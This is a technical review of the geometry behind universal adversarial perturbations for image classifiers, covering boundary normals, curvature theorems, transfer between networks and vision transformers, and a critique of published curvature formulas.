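The argument also depends on the boundary being roughly flat. If the boundary bends towards the images along shared directions, one short perturbation can cross it near many images even when the normals are unrelated. A high fooling rate can therefore come from aligned normals or from shared curvature, and distinguishing the two requires comparing the normals directly.

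### Comparing the normals in a matrix

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for images in the validation set and divided each by its length to get a unit normal. They then used these normals as the columns of a matrix N.

The singular values of N measure how much the columns concentrate in a few directions. The first comes from the unit vector whose squared cosines with all the columns have the largest sum, and it equals the square root of that sum. The second is found the same way among unit vectors perpendicular to that first vector, and so on. Since every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to the number of images.

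Four images are enough to show how this works.

| The four unit normals | Singular values of N |
|---|---|
| All identical | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two identical, the other two exactly opposite | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two identical pairs, perpendicular to each other | 1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |
| Every two at an angle of 60 degrees | 1.58, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| All perpendicular to one another | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The first two rows have the same singular values because squaring a cosine removes its sign. N can therefore show that the normals lie along the same line, but not that they point the same way along it. For a linear classifier with two labels, N has a single nonzero singular value, but adding a fixed vector v to every image moves those on one side towards the boundary and those on the other side away from it, so v can change the labels on one side only.

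For CaffeNet, the singular values of N fall quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random unit vectors as columns fall slowly. The researchers conclude that most of the normals near natural images lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

Adding the squares of the first k singular values and dividing by the number of images gives the average share of a normal's squared length that lies in the best k-dimensional subspace. In the four-image table, this share for k = 1 is 100% in the first two rows, 50% in the third, 62.5% in the fourth and 25% in the last. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the decay of the singular values but do not state this share for CaffeNet.

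Random columns are also a weak baseline. If a network responded only to coarse patterns, its normals would be made of coarse patterns, and the singular values of N would fall faster than those of random columns whatever the images looked like. The fast decay therefore shows that the normals have some common structure, but not that the structure comes from the data. The columns of N also only approximate the normals, because they are DeepFool perturbations, which are often not quite perpendicular to the boundary.

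The share in the first k directions also connects N to the alignment condition of Dohmatob and colleagues, under which a subspace that holds enough of the gradient contains a short perturbation that changes the label. They stack the unit gradients at many images with the same label and prove a theorem on why the top directions of this stack contain successful perturbations. In their two-label setting, using images with the same label largely removes the problem of opposite signs. The theorem concerns the true average over all images, and they set aside the error from estimating it with a finite sample.

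### A test on unseen images

If a small subspace contains most of the normals, even a random vector from it should fool the classifier on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular directions of N and added it to images they had not used to compute N. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole of pixel space.

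The measured 38% is close to what flat boundaries would give. Suppose that all the normals lie in the 100-dimensional subspace and that every margin is 50. A random vector in the subspace has a typical cosine of 1/√100 = 0.1 with a given normal, so a step of length 2,000 typically moves the image 200 towards the boundary or away from it. The step crosses the boundary if the cosine is at least 0.025, which happens about 40% of the time. The rate can't exceed 50% in this model, because half of all random vectors point away from any given flat boundary.

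The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction barely depends on how much of each normal lies in the subspace. If the subspace contained only a quarter of each normal's squared length, the calculation would still give 31%. Real margins also vary, and an ImageNet photograph has boundaries with hundreds of other labels, so a vector that points away from the nearest boundary may still cross another one. The test shows that the normals of new images lean towards this subspace far more than they would by chance, but not that they lie almost entirely within it.

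### Why one vector can fool more than half of the images

Universal perturbations fool 78% or more of the images, well above the 50% limit for a random vector when each image has a single flat boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their algorithm chooses a particular direction in the subspace to raise the fooling rate, rather than picking a vector at random.

Such a direction can exist because the networks have many labels. Suppose the scores are linear and v raises the score of one label, say "macaw", faster than every other score. Adding enough of v then gives every image the label "macaw", which changes the label of every image that didn't already have it. The boundaries between "macaw" and the other labels have different normals, but v has a positive dot product with all of them when they point towards the "macaw" side.

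The labels of the altered images partly fit this account. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew an arrow from each label to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed several separate groups, and within each group most of them led to one dominant label. The algorithm was not designed to favour any label. The researchers suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of pixel space, but did not measure these regions.

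### The flat-boundary theorem

In the 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the idea of a shared subspace into a theorem. It makes two assumptions about almost all images, with every margin set to 1:

- There is an m-dimensional subspace S that contains most of each normal. More precisely, the projection of r(x) onto S has a length of at least 1 − ξ.
- The boundary is locally flat, in the sense that any step v reaching the flat approximation, forwards or backwards, changes the label of x + v or x − v. This has to hold for all steps up to a length of ρ.

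If both hold for

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is about 2.718, then there is a vector v of length at most ρ such that v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images.

The proof uses a vector v drawn at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. For a given image, the cosine between v and the part of the normal inside S is typically about 1/√m. The chance that its absolute value is below δ/√(em) is at most δ. If it is larger, v or −v reaches the boundary. For each image, v or −v therefore fools the classifier with probability at least 1 − δ. On average over v, this holds for at least that share of images, so some v must achieve at least that share.

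In the theorem, an image counts as fooled if either adding or subtracting the vector changes its label. Both signs are allowed because a fixed vector can fool only the images on one side of a two-label linear classifier's boundary. Fooling 80% of images in this sense is therefore easier than reaching a fooling rate of 80%, which requires the same sign for every image.

For m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is √271.8 / 0.2, or about 82 margins. With a typical margin of 50, this is roughly 4,000, twice the length of the universal perturbations on ImageNet. Some of the excess arises because the proof gives a loose bound. If we calculate the distribution of the cosine directly, a random vector of about 40 margins, or 2,000, is enough to fool 80% of the images when we can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image. With the sign fixed, the rate is half of that, which matches the 40%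 calculated for the test on unseen images.

The flat model seems to do rather well on this calculation, but the result depends on m being 100. The researchers chose that number for their test and did not measure it as the dimension of the shared subspace. In the 2017 paper, they report that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are labels. With m = 1,000 on ImageNet, the theorem's bound rises to about 260 margins, or 13,000, and the direct calculation gives about 6,200. A linear classifier with a thousand labels has m = 999, so its figures are almost the same.

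Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model "fails to exhaustively explain" the vulnerability of deep networks. They are right to be cautious, because a large upper bound does not rule out a shorter universal perturbation. The theorem is about random vectors in S, whereas the algorithm selects a good one. The theorem also assumes nothing about the normals except that they lie near S. If the normals favour some directions within S, or share a sign, a much shorter v could work even with a flat boundary.

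An experiment with LeNet on CIFAR-10 gives a better reason for doubting the flat model. The researchers drew random vectors from two subspaces, one built from the normals and one built from directions along which the boundary bends towards many images. They scaled both to a fifth of the length at which random noise fools the network on most images. The vectors from the curved subspace fooled it on nearly 85% of the validation images, and those from the subspace of normals fooled it on fewer. The experiment covers only one small network, but it suggests that shared normals are only part of the explanation. The 2017 paper's second theorem explains the rest through shared positive curvature.

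### Transfer between networks

A perturbation built for one network often fools others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested every pair of their six networks, using perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 10. For each perturbation, the table gives the average, lowest and highest fooling rates on the other five networks.

| Built for | Average on the other five | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
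| VGG-16 | 62.4% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 61.3% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-F | 50.4% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 49.9% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| ResNet-152 | 47.1% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 42.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |

The perturbation for VGG-19 fools every other network on at least 53% of the images. The highest rates, between 72% and 74%, are between networks of similar design, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F. Even the lowest rate, for GoogLeNet's perturbation on VGG-16, is 39%.

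These numbers suggest that the boundaries of different networks share some feature near the same images, but they don't show whether it is orientation, curvature or the position of a few dominant labels. To test orientation, one could build N for each of two networks and measure the angles between the top singular directions of the two matrices. The 2016 paper does not make this comparison.

The transfer rates also need to be compared with a random-noise baseline, because part of each rate may be due to the size of the change alone. The 10% figure for random noise comes from CaffeNet at an l2 norm of 2,000, but a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 10 can have an l2 norm of up to 3,880. Random noise that large would fool more than 10% of the images.

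### Vision transformers and image-text models

The six networks in the founding study are all convolutional and date from 2012 to 2016. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and use all the other patches to compute the representation of each one. Others learn from pictures paired with text. Universal perturbations work on both kinds of model, but no one appears to have published a counterpart of the matrix N for either. Recent studies instead report fooling rates, losses of accuracy or properties of internal layers.

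Fooling rates are a poor substitute for comparing the normals directly, because they also depend on the margins. If a perturbation fools fewer images on a transformer than on a convolutional network, the transformer's normals may be less alike, or its margins may be larger. To tell which, researchers would have to estimate r(x) for each network.

The most extensive recent results are for CLIP, a family of models trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a common space. These models classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each label and picking the closest. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a single perturbation using up to 64 CLIP image encoders and tested it on nine others. Its l-infinity norm is 12 on the 255 scale, slightly above the older limit of 10. Its average success rate was 75.6% over eight image collections and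 63.4% on ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing the loss of accuracy by the original accuracy, so a fall from 70% to 26% gives a success rate of 63%. This differs from a fooling rate, which also counts images that change from one wrong label to another.

They search for a v that moves a picture's representation as far as possible, averaged over many pictures and encoders, without using a decision boundary. The success of this v implies that many pictures are sensitive to the same change. That fits shared structure near the data, but it is only weak evidence about which way any boundary points. A perturbation built this way also degraded the captions that larger models produce from CLIP representations. The caption score of one such model, BLIP2, fell by 64% on a standard collection of photographs. Captions are free text with no fixed list of labels, so the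 definition of a decision boundary does not apply to them.

Huang and colleagues found that perturbations built on convolutional CLIP encoders do poorly against transformers, while those built on transformers carry over to convolutional encoders. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer from transformers to convolutional networks using ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their best perturbations from four transformers fooled five convolutional networks on an average of 39.5% to 54.6% of images, not far from the averages of 43% to 62% for the 2016 perturbations.

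If transfer depended only on how similar two networks' normals are, it should work about equally well in both directions. Huang and colleagues describe transformers as generally more robust and harder to fool. This could mean that transformers have larger margins, which would explain the imbalance, but they did not measure margins, so this remains a guess.

The training method matters too, even when the architecture stays the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with and without labels. Under universal perturbations, the network trained with labels lost 50% of its accuracy. The one trained with MoCoV3, a method that learns by matching altered copies of the same picture, lost 38%, and one trained with an early version of that method lost 77%. Replacing the ResNet with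 a vision transformer made MoCoV3 less robust but made DINO, another method that learns without labels, more robust. These differences are a reason not to treat "transformers" as a single case, though they too could come from either margins or normals.

The studies from 2026 address other questions. *VisInject* (2026) tests universal images on models that answer questions about pictures. Its dataset contains 21 universal images, 147 altered photographs and 6,615 pairs of model responses, with the text of the responses scored on two scales. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes singular vectors, but of the weights in a transformer's intermediate layers. These vectors show which signals a layer amplifies or suppresses, whereas the singular vectors of N show which directions the boundary normals of many images share. The paper treats decision-boundary geometry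 as a separate line of explanation.

The closest counterpart to N for transformers is in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* by Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024). They use the Jacobian of a hidden layer, the matrix of rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel. They look for the single v that causes the largest total change in the layer's outputs over 256 images. If the layer's only output were the score difference F, and they summed the squared changes, v would be the top singular direction of the images' stacked gradients. That would be nearly the same calculation as for N, but it would give more weight to images with steep gradients and use gradients at the images instead of at the boundary.

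At an l-infinity norm of 10, perturbations of this kind fooled two transformers, ViT-B on 26% of the images and DeiT-B on 31%. Both rates fall within the range for the older convolutional networks, which ran from 13% for EfficientNet-B3 to 50% for ResNet-101. Kuvshinova and colleagues also built sparse perturbations, which change only 5% of the pixels but can change them by any amount. These fooled ViT-B on 52.5% of the images.

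The sparse perturbation for ViT-B forms a nearly regular grid along the edges of the patches that the transformer divides each image into. It was most effective when aimed at the first layer of the encoder. Many images do share a sensitive direction in this case, but its shape comes from how the network processes images and would be much the same whatever the images showed.

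## Is the boundary flat or curved, and are the curved directions shared?

Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, measures the boundary's curvature in every direction and finds that, near a typical image, it is almost flat in nearly all directions and clearly curved in a few. He uses this to resolve what he calls a seeming paradox. Random subspaces meet the boundary about where they would meet a flat one, but universal perturbations are short enough to suggest that it curves. A random direction has only a small component along the few curved directions, whereas a search for universal perturbations can find them.

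### Measuring how the boundary bends

Let x be an image with label i, let z be the nearest point to x on the boundary between labels i and j, and let F again be the score difference f_i − f_j, which is positive on x's side of the boundary. The Hessian H of F is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope of F along one pixel changes as another pixel changes.

Take a step of length t from z along a unit vector v that is tangent to the boundary. The slope of F in this direction is zero, so F changes by only about t²(vᵀHv)/2. If this change is negative, the step has ended on the far side, and the boundary there lies closer to the image than the tangent plane does. Dividing by the length of the gradient, |∇F|, turns the change in F into a distance. The boundary has moved towards the image by about κt²/2, where

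κ = −vᵀHv / |∇F|.

This κ is the curvature along v, with the usual sign: positive where the boundary bows in towards the image, negative where it bows away. (Papers that use f_j − f_i instead have no minus sign in the formula.)

The first principal curvature is the largest κ among all tangent directions, the second is the largest among tangent directions perpendicular to that direction, and so on. In d dimensions, the d − 1 principal curvatures are eigenvalues of the d × d matrix −PHP/|∇F|. Here P = I − nnᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and n = ∇F/|∇F| is the unit normal. Multiplying a vector by P removes its component along n. The matrix's remaining eigenvalue is always zero because it corresponds to the normal direction, so it is not a curvature of the boundary.

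We can check the formula for κ on a sphere. If label i fills a ball of radius r around the origin, we can use F(x) = r² − |x|². On the boundary, the gradient has length 2r, and vᵀHv = −2 for every unit vector v. So κ = 2/(2r) = 1/r in all d − 1 tangent directions, which is the known curvature of a sphere. Because curvature is one divided by a length, we need to compare it with the margin to judge whether it is large. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 5 bends tightly for an image with a margin of 1, but only very slightly for an image with a margin of 0.01.

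The formula needs second derivatives, which many networks lack. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small cells. H is therefore zero inside each cell, and the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) uses the angle between adjacent pieces to define curvature in such a network, and sets this out in a theorem. Moosavi Dezfooli instead compares the gradients at two points a small distance h apart, which picks up the creases between them but makes the result depend on h. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with ELU, a smoother unit.

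### Regions of one label are connected but not convex

Before measuring curvature, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether all the points with one label form a single region or many scattered ones. They tried to join pairs of these points by a path on which every point has that label. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If that line crosses points with another label, the algorithm moves the midpoint the shortest distance that gives it the right label, then repeats the procedure on both halves.

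They ran the algorithm on CaffeNet for 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds, and it found a path between the two images in every pair. The first kind consisted of two ImageNet photographs with the same predicted label. The second consisted of a photograph and a picture of something else, which they had perturbed slightly so that CaffeNet gave it the same label. The third consisted of a photograph and random noise perturbed in the same way.

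The paths were also nearly straight. Moosavi Dezfooli reports that they had ten intermediate points on average and were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. But a path that much longer, with a single bend in the middle, would still be 0.7% of the total distance away from the line at the bend. For two photographs 50,000 apart, that is about 350, or seven times CaffeNet's typical margin.

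The test cannot prove that the regions are connected, because it checks the label only at sample points along each path. The points were 10,000 times closer together than the two images, so for the same two photographs they would be 5 apart, a tenth of a typical margin. The test could miss a strip of another label narrower than that. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether a closed loop inside a region can be filled by a surface that also stays inside, which is a stronger property than being connected. A ring is connected but lacks this property, because any surface filling a loop around the hole would have to cross the hole.

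A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The classification regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. A connected region whose boundary never bends away from it is convex, so each of these regions must have negative curvature somewhere on its boundary, though not necessarily near an image.

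### Flat in most directions, with a negative bias

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues showed that the boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights, which gave reason to expect strongly curved boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues studied two trained networks, LeNet and a larger convolutional network called NiN. They computed the principal curvatures at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images.

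Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero. The rest had both signs, but negative values outweighed positive ones. The average over all directions was negative near 97% of the images for LeNet and near 94% for NiN. (The table that gives these percentages labels them as positive, but the text and the detection method below both require negative.)

The bias can be used to detect adversarial examples. When DeepFool moves an image just across the boundary, the nearest boundary point hardly changes, but the image now sees the surface from the other side, so a boundary that curved away from the original image curves toward the altered one. The average curvature was positive for 96% of the altered images on LeNet and 93% on NiN. These figures follow from the first pair, so they are not independent evidence of the bias.

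The same method separated original from altered ImageNet photographs with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, which suggests that the bias also exists in larger networks. It worked less well when the perturbations were two or five times as long. To save computation, Fawzi and colleagues evaluated the Hessian at the image rather than at the boundary, so the ImageNet result is less direct than the CIFAR-10 result.

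Moosavi Dezfooli argues that the boundary can curve away from the images on both sides of it because images are so sparse in pixel space that two of them never lie opposite each other across the same piece of boundary. Each image can then have its own piece that curves away from it.

Part of the bias may also come from measuring curvature at the boundary points nearest to the images. If you stand beside a corrugated iron wall, the nearest point is always a ridge that sticks out towards you, whichever side you are on, although the wall as a whole is flat. Similarly, the nearest point of a wavy boundary tends to be one where the boundary curves away from the image. The margin also limits only positive curvature at the nearest point. A negative average at these points is therefore weaker evidence about the whole boundary than about the parts closest to images.

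### Directions that curve the boundary near many images

To find out whether different images share their curved directions, Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved principal directions for 100 training images and stacked them in a matrix. The leading singular vectors of this matrix are the directions that these images have most in common. The researchers then compared the curvature along each singular vector with the curvature along random directions for 1,000 validation images.

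The boundary curved many times more along the leading vectors than along random directions, so a hundred images were enough to find directions along which the boundary curves near new images. The first few vectors look like small striped patches when displayed as images. The comparison uses absolute values, so it shows that the boundary bends strongly along these directions but not which way it bends.

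The network is also sensitive along the shared directions. Noise confined to the first 200 changed far more labels than equally strong noise perpendicular to them. Fawzi and colleagues also projected various vectors onto the 200-dimensional subspace that these directions span. The table gives the length of each projection as a fraction of the vector's length.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
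| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Slight shift of the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The value for random noise is what we would expect by chance, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. The subspace contains about 40% of the squared length of a DeepFool perturbation but only 1% of that of the difference between two images. A straight line between two photographs with the same label therefore moves very little in the directions where the boundary bends, which fits the path experiment, where such lines usually stay inside the region.

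The value of 0.64 is surprising because an image's minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it lands, while the principal directions at that point are tangent to it. The perturbation therefore cannot lie along the image's own curved directions. If the measurements are right, directions in which the boundary curves near some images must be close to the normals near others. Shared curvature and shared orientation would then involve some of the same directions, which makes it harder to tell which of the two properties a universal perturbation exploits.

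### The curved-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that shared positive curvature is enough for a short universal perturbation to exist. As in their flat-boundary theorem, every margin is 1. The theorem assumes an m-dimensional subspace S in which, for almost every image, most directions v satisfy the following condition. In the plane that contains v and r(x), the boundary bends towards the image at least as strongly as a fixed amount κ. Let β be the share of directions in S for which this may fail, and let

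ρ = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

If the boundary keeps this shape out to a distance ρ from each image, a single vector of length at most ρ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the images. Unlike in the flat-boundary theorem, the vector has the same sign for every image.

For m = 100, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the first term is √(4.605/100)/0.1, or about 2.15, and the second is 1/√0.1, or about 3.16, so the bound is about 5.3 margins. If β is zero, one vector of that length fools the classifier on at least 80% of the images. The flat-boundary theorem gives about 82 margins for the same m and δ.

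The geometry in the plane of v and r(x) explains the difference. With κ = 0.1, the boundary lies inside a circle of radius 5 margins that touches it at the image's nearest boundary point. The image is 1 margin from that point and therefore 4 from the circle's centre. If the image moves at right angles to r(x), it reaches the circle after √(25 − 16) = 3 margins, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary in that direction. The bound exceeds 3 mainly because a random v in S is not exactly perpendicular to r(x) and may point partly away from the boundary.

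The radius is 5, not 10, because the paper's quadratic formula omits the usual factor of one half, so its κ is half the ordinary curvature. The paper's definition also reverses the inequality in the condition for a label change. The calculation here uses the correct version from the proof.

Much gentler curvature would be enough to explain the perturbations found on ImageNet, which are 2,000 long, or about 40 typical margins on CaffeNet. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the theorem gives 40 margins when κ is about 0.0075, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of 67 margins. A boundary that bends this little would look nearly flat at the distance of a minimal perturbation.

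Like the proof for flat boundaries, this one draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. So in practice, one can find a subspace with shared positive curvature, and almost any random vector in it should be a universal perturbation.

### Testing the recipe

For LeNet on CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such a subspace from 100 training images. They computed the Hessian at each image's nearest boundary point, removed its component along the normal, averaged the 100 matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Positive and negative curvatures along the same direction tend to cancel in the average, so the top eigenvectors are directions along which the boundary curves around many of the images.

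On 1,000 validation images, the average curvature over random directions in the curved subspace was clearly positive as long as the subspace was small. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. According to Moosavi Dezfooli, the best vectors drawn from the subspace of normals fooled 65%.

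He also applied the recipe to CaffeNet on ImageNet, where the Hessian is so large that he used only 200 images and the single most positively curved direction. The resulting perturbation, with the usual length of 2,000, fooled 67.2% of the validation images, compared with 85.4% for the 2016 algorithm. He contrasts this with 38% for a vector from the subspace of normals, but that vector was drawn at random from a 100-dimensional subspace, whereas his perturbation used the direction with the most positive curvature. The comparison on LeNet is fairer because both vectors were random.

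These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test all of it. The theorem requires a certain amount of curvature relative to the margin throughout the plane of v and r(x), including along the normal. The experiment measured only tangent directions. The reported average also isn't divided by |∇F|, so its sign is informative but its size can't be used in the formula for ρ. A high fooling rate doesn't show that curvature is responsible, since the curved directions may overlap with the normals of other images. If a vector worked purely through curvature, subtracting it would fool the same images as adding it, because a symmetric bend is the same in both directions. Reporting how often both signs work on the same image would distinguish curvature from overlap with the normals.

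The subspaces of different networks overlap too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared those of LeNet and NiN through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, the second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first several angles were very small, far below those between two random subspaces. They also plotted cross-sections of VGG-16's boundary along a direction from CaffeNet's subspace, and the boundary was positively curved in most of them. These results are more direct evidence for shared geometry than the transfer of perturbations between networks, although NiN and LeNet are both convolutional networks trained on the same photographs.

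### How a negative average can hide shared positive directions

Near most images, then, the average curvature is negative, yet there are shared directions along which it is positive. Both can be true because the first average covers all directions and the second covers only the shared ones. As an invented example, suppose that of the boundary's 3,071 principal curvatures near a CIFAR-10 image, 50 are +0.02, 300 are −0.01 and the remaining 2,721 are zero. They add up to 1 − 3 = −2, so the average is about −0.00065. Nearly nine directions in ten are flat and the average is slightly negative, much as Fawzi and colleagues found.

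Suppose that the 50 positive directions are the same for every image, while the 300 negative ones differ from image to image. When the curvature is averaged over many images, the negative part spreads out evenly to about −0.001 in every direction. The 50 shared directions keep most of their +0.02 and become the top eigenvectors. A universal perturbation can point along any of them without moving the image along the negative directions, so the negative curvature doesn't counteract it.

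It is unknown whether the negative directions vary more than the positive ones. If the negative directions were also shared, the most negative eigenvalues of the average Hessian would be as prominent as the most positive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report only the most positive eigenvalues, so their results don't settle the question.

### Curvature within per-image subspaces

Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature on a naturally trained ResNet-50 with ELU units. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they used the boundary points along the first ten perpendicular directions their search had found. Every one of these points had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

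To measure how much the boundary bends within a subspace, they took the matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures and restricted it to that subspace. The curvatures were much more extreme within the per-image subspaces than within random ones. If most principal curvatures are near zero, random subspaces should look nearly flat, because each of their directions mixes thousands of flat directions with a few curved ones. The boundary therefore bends most in the directions along which it is also close, which is consistent with the large share of DeepFool perturbations in the curved subspace of Fawzi and colleagues.

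The mean curvature was mostly negative, both over all directions and within the per-image subspaces. This supports the earlier finding, now with a more modern network. It is also compatible with the finding of shared positive directions, since Paiton and colleagues chose each subspace for one image and never compared directions across images. A check on the larger WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave similar curvature profiles. On MNIST the curvatures were smaller overall.

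Negative curvature also suggests that the boundary may bulge towards an image in several places, one near each direction that the search finds, and recede between them. Some of the published cross-sections look like this, with the boundary much farther away between two of the directions than along either, but in most the distance changes smoothly.

The researchers also measured curvature at boundary points that separate two test images and were not chosen for being close to either. The mean curvature was smaller there than at the boundary points reached by adversarial perturbations. We would expect this difference if the search for nearby points picks out places where the boundary bulges towards the image (the corrugated-wall effect), but the boundary could also be more curved near images for other reasons.

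### Were the earlier curvature formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues claim that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for principal curvature. If they were right, the findings on flatness, sign and shared directions would all be in doubt. They criticize the projected Hessian, PHP/|∇F|, which they attribute to Poole and colleagues and, with a different P, to Moosavi Dezfooli. They argue that projecting the Hessian cannot give the curvature of a decision boundary, and that one must first use the implicit function theorem to write the boundary as the graph of a function with one fewer input.

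Their main evidence is a test on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For each formula, they list the average absolute error over all the curvatures it returns. The table shows four of the nine cases, along with the errors that three explanations predict.

| Dimensions n, radius r | Listed error, Poole | 1/(rn) | Listed error, Moosavi Dezfooli | Predicted by his printed P | Predicted by a coding slip |
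|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
| 5, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 72 | 1.6 | 72 |
| 10, 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 150,000 | 1,592 | 159,920 |

The errors listed for Poole and colleagues equal 1/(rn) in all nine cases. A correct formula would give the same errors if the test also counted the zero in the normal direction as a curvature. The n − 1 real curvatures would have no error and the extra zero would be off by 1/r, so dividing by n gives 1/(rn). The 2016 paper counts only the n − 1 principal curvatures. For a CIFAR-10 image, including the extra zero would change the average curvature by about one part in 3,000.

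A second test compares the product of all the curvatures on a hyperboloid. This test is also unfair to a formula that returns an extra zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

Paiton and colleagues also derive the formula that they reject. Before they use the implicit function theorem, they show that the curvature along tangent directions is minus the projected Hessian (the Hessian of F in those directions) divided by |∇F|.

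The paper's final formula has an error as printed. Suppose the last coordinate, n, equals a function g of the others along the boundary. Differentiating f twice along the boundary then gives the mixed terms f_in·g_j + f_jn·g_i, where subscripts denote derivatives. The paper has f_jn·(g_i + g_j) instead, which changes when i and j are swapped. The second derivatives of a smooth function can't change that way. The error doesn't show up in the sphere test because all the mixed second derivatives of |x|² are zero.

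The slip may have had no effect on their measurements. For numerical stability, they recommend rotating the coordinates before the calculation. If the rotation points the last axis along the gradient, g has zero slope at the boundary point and the faulty terms vanish, again leaving the projected Hessian.

Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis and the 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues both give P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without dividing the gradient by its length. This matrix removes the normal component only if the gradient has length 1. On a sphere of radius 1 with F = |x|², the gradient has length 2, and the formula gives a curvature of 9 in the normal direction, where the correct value is zero.

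But the listed errors do not match this formula either. All nine match a calculation that subtracts the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix, if the paper truncated its values instead of rounding them. A program does this if it multiplies the gradient by itself as an inner product, which gives one number, instead of an outer product, which gives a matrix. The huge errors in that column therefore seem to come from the test and not from the thesis, though only the code could confirm this.

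The faulty P appears in three places in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis, including the algorithm for detecting adversarial examples, but the surrounding text suggests that it is a misprint and was not used in the computations. Moosavi Dezfooli describes P as the projection onto the tangent space and derives the average curvature in a way that works only for a true projection. Moosavi Dezfooli also writes that the plotted principal curvatures come from the formula for κ along tangent directions, which does not involve P. Paiton and colleagues allow that earlier studies may have computed the right values in their own settings.

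If the faulty P entered the calculations, it would most affect the finding about shared directions. A long gradient would amplify the normal component of the Hessian instead of removing it, so some of the "curved directions" would be normals. That would also explain why so much of each DeepFool perturbation lies in the curved subspace. The finding that the boundary is flat in most directions is safer, because an error along one direction out of 3,072 cannot make thousands of others look flat.

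## Why would the boundary lie close to the data in shared directions?

Measuring the distances, normals and curvatures of a trained network's boundary shows its shape, but not why training produces that shape. The shared directions could be the ones that separate the classes in the training data. They could also be patterns that the network's layers amplify in every image. Or they could lead off the data manifold, into parts of pixel space with no training images, where the training loss doesn't penalise the boundary for being close to the data. These explanations overlap, and several experiments provide evidence about more than one.

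### Directions that separate the classes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that a network is vulnerable in the same directions that it uses to classify. To find these directions, they used the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for curved subspaces, but ran it once for each label. For a label such as "frog", they took images with other labels, found a point near each image on the boundary with "frog", and averaged the curvature matrices at these points. They then ranked the eigenvectors of the average, each of which is a direction, from the most positively curved to the most negatively curved.

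They then changed how much of a single direction each image contained and recorded the label's score. Along positively curved directions, the score rose whether they added or subtracted the pattern, until the classifier gave most images that label. Along negatively curved directions, both adding and subtracting the pattern made images that already had the label lose it. Flat directions had almost no effect. The curve of score against amount had nearly the same shape for most images, only shifted up or down. One pattern that changed the classifier's label from bird to frog looked like scattered gashes and had no visible connection to frogs.

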